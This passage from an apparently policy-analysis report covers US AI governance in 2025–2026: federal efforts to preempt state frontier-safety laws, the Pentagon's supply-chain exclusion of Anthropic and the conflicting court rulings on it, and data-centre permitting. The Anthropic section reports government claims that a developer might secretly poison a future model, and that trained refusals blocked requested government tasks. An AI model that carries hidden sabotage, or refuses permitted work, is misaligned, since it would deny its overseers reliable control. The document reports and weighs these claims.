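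Amodei's position is harder for Clayton to answer, because Amodei also wants American companies to lead. He thinks a lead is worth having partly because it allows time for caution. The administration has already used some of the lead that way. It kept the newest American model offline for 18 days over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials who believed that every week counted would have done neither. They may disagree with Amodei less about whether the country can accept a delay than about whether to write down in advance who can order one, and on what grounds.

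## The federal effort to override state AI laws

Laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and the states can fine those that don't. No federal statute imposes comparable duties. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, arguing that the country is in an AI race. The administration is thus using AI's national importance as a reason to limit what states may require of AI companies.

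### What the states can demand

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

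SB 53 doesn't let California order a developer to take a model offline. But a developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so a company that has promised to withhold a model above some level of danger risks a fine for releasing it anyway. This constraint is weak because the company writes the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. A million-dollar fine is also small for a company worth hundreds of billions.

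New York's RAISE Act came closer to giving the state power to halt a model's release. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the law more like California's. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and, according to Mondaq, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

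California's AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to register with the state. Another California bill, SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over harm. Developers could still have released uncertified models, but without that protection. Illinois took up frontier safety in SB 315.

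States can also use laws that have nothing to do with AI. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August. A month later, nonprofit groups asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). A state court can hear such a request, though a freeze is a lot to ask of one judge.

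### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It starts from the premise that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Trump argued that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, and that state laws stand in the way for three reasons: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states make companies build ideological bias into their models; and some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

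Trump then gave a series of instructions:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
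- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The FTC was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices does the same.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a statute for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The draft statute was to exempt state laws on child safety, on data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and on the state's own use of AI. The exemptions did not include frontier safety. They also applied only to the draft statute, so they didn't limit the task force.

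### Why an order is not enough

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress override state law. A president can displace a state rule only with power that one of those sources gives him. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider certain convictions to comply with an international court's judgment. Texas refused, and the justices held that the president's memorandum could not bind the state. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made the same point about the AI order, writing that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State*, 2026).

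The order was drafted around this limit. Trump did not declare any state law void, and told his officials to find someone who could.

Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Courts also infer preemption when a company can't obey both federal and state law, when a state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when Congress has taken over a whole field. States can still keep some authority over matters related to a field that Congress has taken over.

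In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until a state commission could find that a proven, federally approved way existed to dispose of their waste permanently. Pacific Gas & Electric and another utility sued. They argued that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government and that a state ban defeated the purpose of the Atomic Energy Act, which was partly to promote nuclear power. The federal government supported them.

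The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. It held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, apart from limited powers that Congress had given the states, so a state could not block a plant because it feared radiation. But Congress had left states their traditional authority to decide whether they needed more power stations, what kind to build and what customers should pay. The Court accepted California's economic reason for the ban, which was that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down at great cost. It also held that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power at all costs, and that states could still allow its development to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

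National importance alone didn't override the states in this case, even though the federal government argued in court that it should. The states lost their say over radiation because a federal regulator had taken over the job, with power to refuse a licence to any plant. By contrast, the order of December 2025 proposed to remove state AI duties without replacing them with a federal licence or any other safety duty of similar force.

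### The lawsuits

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memorandum establishing it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's language about dominance. The Justice Department's later Super Intelligence task force has since taken over the litigation task force's work.

Trump's order listed interstate commerce first among the possible grounds for a suit. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. Elon Musk's company xAI used this argument when it sued Colorado on 9 April over a 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination". The law required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from biased decisions in areas such as hiring and health care. xAI complained that it covered any system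 that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

The Supreme Court has made this argument hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Effects outside the state are not enough alone to invalidate a law that treats local and outside businesses alike, as state AI laws generally do.

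The Justice Department joined xAI's case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department made a different argument, claiming that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In its view, the state was making companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between races and sexes while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

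No court has ruled on that claim. Three days after the department stepped in, a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold. Colorado's attorney general had asked for the pause jointly with xAI and the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), although McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the court as having blocked the law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law in its place. Companies must still tell people when an automated system helps to make an important decision about them, and must offer an explanation and human review. They no longer have to prevent discriminatory results or send the state impact assessments.

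The administration could fairly call this a success, though the lawsuit may not have caused it. Colorado had already postponed the old law once, businesses and even some consumer advocates had criticised it from the start, and a working group that Polis convened the previous autumn had recommended changes.

Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI "nudification" tools despite federal opposition. Its legislature passed the ban in May, with only one vote against in the two chambers, to outlaw AI tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban violated free speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification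 ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI*. On 4 September he also refused a longer-lasting injunction. According to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*, he found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it faced irreparable harm, and that the public interest "steeply" favoured the state. The case continues, and he may still strike down the ban.

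Neither case tests a frontier safety law. The equal protection claim has no obvious application to SB 53, since a duty to report a safety incident has nothing to do with race or sex. The free speech claim is the more serious threat. xAI argued in Colorado that forced disclosure is compelled speech, and a developer could make the same argument about having to publish a safety framework. Courts usually give states more room to require businesses to disclose facts, but it is unclear how they would treat a document in which a company must give its views on catastrophe.

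### The broadband money

The funding condition applies to a $42.45 billion programme to bring fast internet to places without it. After approving every state's construction plans, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency expected $21 billion to be left over (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). States want to spend it on related needs such as training and telehealth. New Hampshire alone has nearly $200 million at stake (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

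Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, and it used this power to push them to raise the drinking age to 21. The Supreme Court allowed that in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), but required conditions to be clear, related to the programme's purpose and not so harsh that they amount to coercion. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* raised doubts about whether the conditions in Trump's executive order are related to the broadband programme's purpose and whether they are coercive. Laying cable has little to do with frontier AI safety. The order tries to connect the two by having the agency explain how a patchwork of state AI laws harms applications that depend on fast networks.

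A more basic problem is that Congress included no condition about AI laws when it wrote the broadband programme in 2021. The administration relies instead on clauses about approving plans and using funds, as Lawfare explains. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) replied in a letter to the agency that Congress had deliberately given states flexibility in spending the leftover money.

Courts have had little to review because the agency has repeatedly delayed its decision. It first planned to define an "onerous" law by 11 March. In April Lutnick promised new guidance on the leftover funds within a couple of months, and in June the agency's head promised it by the end of the summer. At the end of September six senators, two of them Republicans, were still asking for the guidance. The threat may have worked even without a rule, since legislators who don't know which laws will cost their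 state money have a reason to pass none. longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reported in May that AI bills in Louisiana had stopped after White House pressure.

### Rules from federal agencies

An agency can preempt state law with a regulation, but only within the power Congress has given it. In 2019, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to forbid state rules on net neutrality. The FCC had decided that it lacked authority to impose such rules itself, and the court held that it therefore could not stop the states from imposing them. The FCC's authority over companies that train AI models is at least as doubtful, because Congress created the agency to regulate communications by wire and radio.

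The FTC has wider authority over business. Federal law forbids companies to deceive customers, and the FTC's theory is that a developer breaks this law if it complies with a state requirement to alter a model's truthful answers. Under this theory, the developer cannot obey both laws, so the federal one overrides the state one. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement based on this theory, using Colorado's law as its example. Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

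The theory depends on an unusual idea of deception, since a company that openly adjusts its model to comply with a published law is hardly misleading anyone. A policy statement also doesn't have the force of a regulation. It explains how the commission interprets its statute, and a judge can interpret the statute differently. Even if a court adopted the whole theory, the theory would not apply to the reporting duties in California and New York, which don't require changes to a model's answers.

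### Congress after the November elections

Only Congress could settle the matter, and it has so far declined to. In 2025 Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws and tied it to broadband money. LawAI's *The AI moratorium* describes how they had to revise the wording for the Senate's parliamentarian. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

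The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

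In return, the bill would give the commerce secretary a power the federal government lacks today, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This follows the nuclear pattern more closely than anything the administration has proposed, because the states would give way to a federal official with real authority. It would also give a permanent version of the June power to the office Lutnick holds. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that officials could use such a power against companies they dislike, and recommends requiring the government to defend any shutdown before a judge.

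The November 2026 elections changed who will write the bill's final text. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill around "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may proceed without him.

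Trump would probably veto such a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. But Trump can no longer expect Congress to pass the preemption he asked for. In 2027, the state laws will most likely stay in force and more states will add their own. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Colorado's replacement law and the RAISE Act both take effect two days before the new Congress's term begins.

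### One national rule or fifty

There are reasons to want a single federal rule apart from competition with China. States passed 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to S&P Global. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate at which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, gave an example of how such laws can conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. He added that small firms bear the heaviest costs and may leave states where compliance is too hard. State laws with national reach also raise a democratic objection. Two Republican members of Congress complained that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator", and voters in Ohio indeed have no say in what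 New York requires of a model they use.

At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposed even a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to require federal safety tests and not to preempt state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

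Schruers's argument is strong for most AI laws, which affect thousands of businesses and define their terms differently. It is much weaker for the frontier laws, which bind a few very rich companies. New York amended its law to resemble California's, so a developer that has written one safety framework can send it to both states at little extra cost. Butler proposes that Congress make the strongest state protections national, which would remove even that cost. This would also give the companies the single standard they say they want, so their response to the proposal would be a fair test of whether they object to the number of different rules or to their strictness.

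## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits it had set on the use of its AI. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk under two statutes. A judge in San Francisco found that one designation was unlawful retaliation, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

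Military users had their own version of the model, Claude Gov, with looser terms than those for ordinary customers, which let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two contractual prohibitions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the terms on a model it had already delivered.

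In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

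Whether Claude makes too many mistakes is a technical question that engineers can test, and a supplier knows its own product. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind the technology is a political question, and the Pentagon had better grounds for objecting to a company that tried to settle it through a contract.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides were arguing over who should decide on such uses, not over a planned operation. Pete Hegseth had already answered that question on 9 January by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

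### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

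Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as indispensable to it. Hegseth never carried out the second, so no court has decided whether a statute about production can force a company to sell a model on terms it rejects.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal", told his department to designate it, and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity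 with Anthropic".

The last sentence was potentially the most damaging because, read literally, it would have made Amazon choose between its Pentagon business and its stake in Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for it.

Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The State Department cancelled what it could, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. Meanwhile, the contract talks continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

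### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth used two statutes, and the differences between them largely explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

The older one is Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. Lawfare traces it to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks through malware on a USB drive. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion must address a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

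Section 3252 gives Hegseth no authority over what other agencies buy, or over a defence contractor's unrelated business. Just Security concluded that his statements went far beyond what the section allows. In court, the Justice Department described the designation much more narrowly than he had. It said that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

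The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design, integrity or operation. This definition doesn't mention an adversary. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth found on 3 March that Claude presented a significant risk, that removing it was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. He also found an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately, without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

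Anthropic received notice of the FASCSA exclusion on 4 March but didn't receive the determination behind it until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). By then it had already sued twice. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier challenging a FASCSA exclusion must petition the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days. Challenges to Section 3252 and to the two social media posts belonged in an ordinary trial court, and Anthropic chose one in San Francisco.

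The early rulings favoured opposite sides. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the posts and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Civilian agencies could therefore keep using Claude during the litigation, and defence contractors could use it for anything except their Pentagon work.

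### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin's final ruling in August depended largely on why the government had acted. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

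Much of the evidence Lin relied on came from the government itself, including Hegseth's post and a four-page memorandum by Michael that contained the government's entire rationale for the designation. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the argument became public.

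The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. This argument is serious because Hegseth's deadline, which fell on the day of the announcements, was about contract terms. Lin rejected it, inferring from the continuing talks that officials would have quietly signed a deal after making a public example of Anthropic. The same facts would also fit a buyer using a penalty to get better terms, which is closer to coercion over a contract than to revenge for criticism. But Michael's memorandum is hard to explain that way, since it lists Anthropic's press statements among the reasons for calling the company a threat.

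The litigation undermined the technical case for the designation. Michael had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it cannot access a model once it is on a Pentagon system. Delivered models don't change, and the Pentagon tests each new one before anyone uses it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only the claim that officials could not trust Anthropic.

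Lin also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in Section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts, not open positions on contract terms. Hegseth had not told Congress what milder measures he had considered. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Nobody had shown Anthropic the allegations in advance, so it couldn't correct the mistake about its access to deployed models. Lin held that this violated Anthropic's right to due process.

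She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but declined to defer to a fear of sabotage for which officials could articulate no basis. The government's conduct also made that fear less credible. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

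Although Anthropic won in part, Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by issuing the directive, as well as its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry it out. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

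The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated its product's design and operation by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously", which appear beside the word in the definition, showed that Congress was concerned with bad motives. According to the National Law Review's summary of the opinion, the majority answered that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent, and that the Act concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. This reading doesn't contradict Lin's interpretation of Section 3252, because a company can manipulate its product in the majority's sense without being an adversary who might sabotage a weapon.

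The two courts disagreed more sharply about the danger. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks government users requested, and cited a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

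Lin's earlier account of what appear to be the same incidents is less alarming. The refusals affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude while talking with a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

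Both courts can be right about what Anthropic is able to do, because it can't alter a model it has delivered but does decide how to train the next one. The danger then depends on whether the Pentagon's tests would catch an unwelcome restriction, and the government gave Lin no evidence that they wouldn't. The majority's worry is still plausible, since a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the May hearing, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the worry and Rao's description apply equally to any large model the Pentagon might buy instead, including those from OpenAI or Google.

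The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. In their April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges had already linked the determination to Anthropic's refusal. On due process, the majority found it sufficient that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and let it contest the decision afterwards. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic reported the outcome of its request for reconsideration on 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

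Much of the split comes from a disagreement over deference. Lin asked whether officials believed the reason they gave, and compared that reason with how they behaved. The majority mainly asked whether the record could support a finding of risk, and left it to the secretary to weigh the dangers of a new technology. Few security decisions would fail the majority's test, because almost any supplier of complex software presents some risk.

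Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. In her view, the ruling means a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

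The majority has a good textual point, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law. But under the majority's reading, the definition covers everyone. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a bomb, and by the majority's reasoning they are all manipulating their products. The remaining limits are that the secretary must find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures won't work, and a court that defers heavily to those findings has little left to review.

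### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the petition raises four issues. Anthropic argued that the majority's reading of the Act "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that Hegseth had bypassed the Act's provisions on notice and response. It also argued that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Anthropic objects to the majority's view that the procedural errors were harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The majority's reasoning does seem backwards, because it gives the least protection against an official who has already decided.

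Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. This is hard to accept because the majority's definition covers anyone who sells the government a trained model. The court had not announced a decision by then. Full rehearings are rare, but Anthropic has unusual support. According to its petition, 15 outside briefs have been filed in the case. Those supporting Anthropic include briefs from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

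### Can the military rely on a supplier that says no?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, even in situations nobody foresaw when the contract was signed. This holds even if Anthropic isn't hostile. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. No military could sensibly plan around having to make such a call. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president and Congress can restrain one, but neither chose Amodei. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made this point in April, when he said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

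But all of this supports buying from another vendor, which Anthropic had offered to make easy. Lawfare wrote, "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." The Pentagon responded that ending its own contracts wouldn't keep Claude out of work done by subcontractors. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that the ordinary rules for banning a contractor already restrict subcontracts. Compared with those rules, which also require notice and a hearing before a ban, the special statutes added speed and a damaging label.

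Anthropic argues that the secretary can now turn a failed negotiation into a finding about national security. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company told the D.C. Circuit the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. This seems a fair description of what the majority allowed in military purchasing, but so far the courts have not let the government go further. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work. Lin struck down the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers had stopped defending.

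### Pressure on use, with no control over the model

Neither statute gives the defence secretary authority over what an AI company builds, so he can't use them to inspect a training run, require a safety test or delay a launch. The FASCSA exclusion was in force on 7 April when Anthropic announced its plan to deploy Mythos for cyber defence, and the company didn't need the Pentagon's consent. Lutnick had to use export control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June. The concern then was that Claude's limits were too weak, whereas Hegseth had objected that they were too strict.

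The penalty was lost business. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Most of the estimated loss presumably depended on the government-wide ban and the boycott that Lin blocked, so the remaining exclusion should cost much less. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the spring. A smaller developer with one large military customer might not have survived the same treatment, and might not have been willing to risk it.

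The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still influence training indirectly. If a restriction trained into a model counts against its supplier, developers that want military work have a reason to leave such safeguards out, at least from the versions they sell to the Pentagon. The ruling gives officials no way to check whether the resulting models are safe.

Since Hegseth's January memorandum, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon should expect to have to allow any lawful use of its models. A company that objects is better off refusing before it signs a contract, because the Pentagon reacts more strongly to losing a model it already depends on. A company that does no military work would probably avoid a supply chain designation, but the government could still invoke the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth raised because he valued Claude.

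It is less clear whether a company should refuse in public. Anthropic might have lost only its contract by staying quiet, if Lin is right about the government's motive. But if Katsas is right, the refusal itself was enough to cause the exclusion, and silence would not have helped. A cautious company lawyer would recommend silence in either case, since it would do the company no harm. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of AI companies warned that debate shrinks in this way.

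A refusal also achieves less when a competitor is ready to sell. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with an agreed "safety layer". Amodei told his staff this was "safety theater". Anthropic couldn't stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the two purposes Anthropic had ruled out for Claude, though the Pentagon said it didn't want either use.

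## Data centres: faster permits and the power to stop construction

Frontier developers train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised computers. In July 2025 Trump created a legal designation that helps companies get these buildings approved. Unlike most of the administration's statements about AI, it changes how federal agencies treat particular projects. States, local governments and courts can still delay or stop a data centre, and several have done so.

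### What a qualifying project gains

Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity supply for AI. It also covers what they depend on, including power lines, gas turbines, chips and nuclear equipment (the administration has separately tried to speed up nuclear licensing). A project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

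- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order covers a data centre only if it needs more than 100 megawatts, so almost every data centre it covers also passes the second test. The other tests matter mainly for suppliers, such as chip factories. The order doesn't define "protecting national security", and it sets no criteria for the four secretaries.

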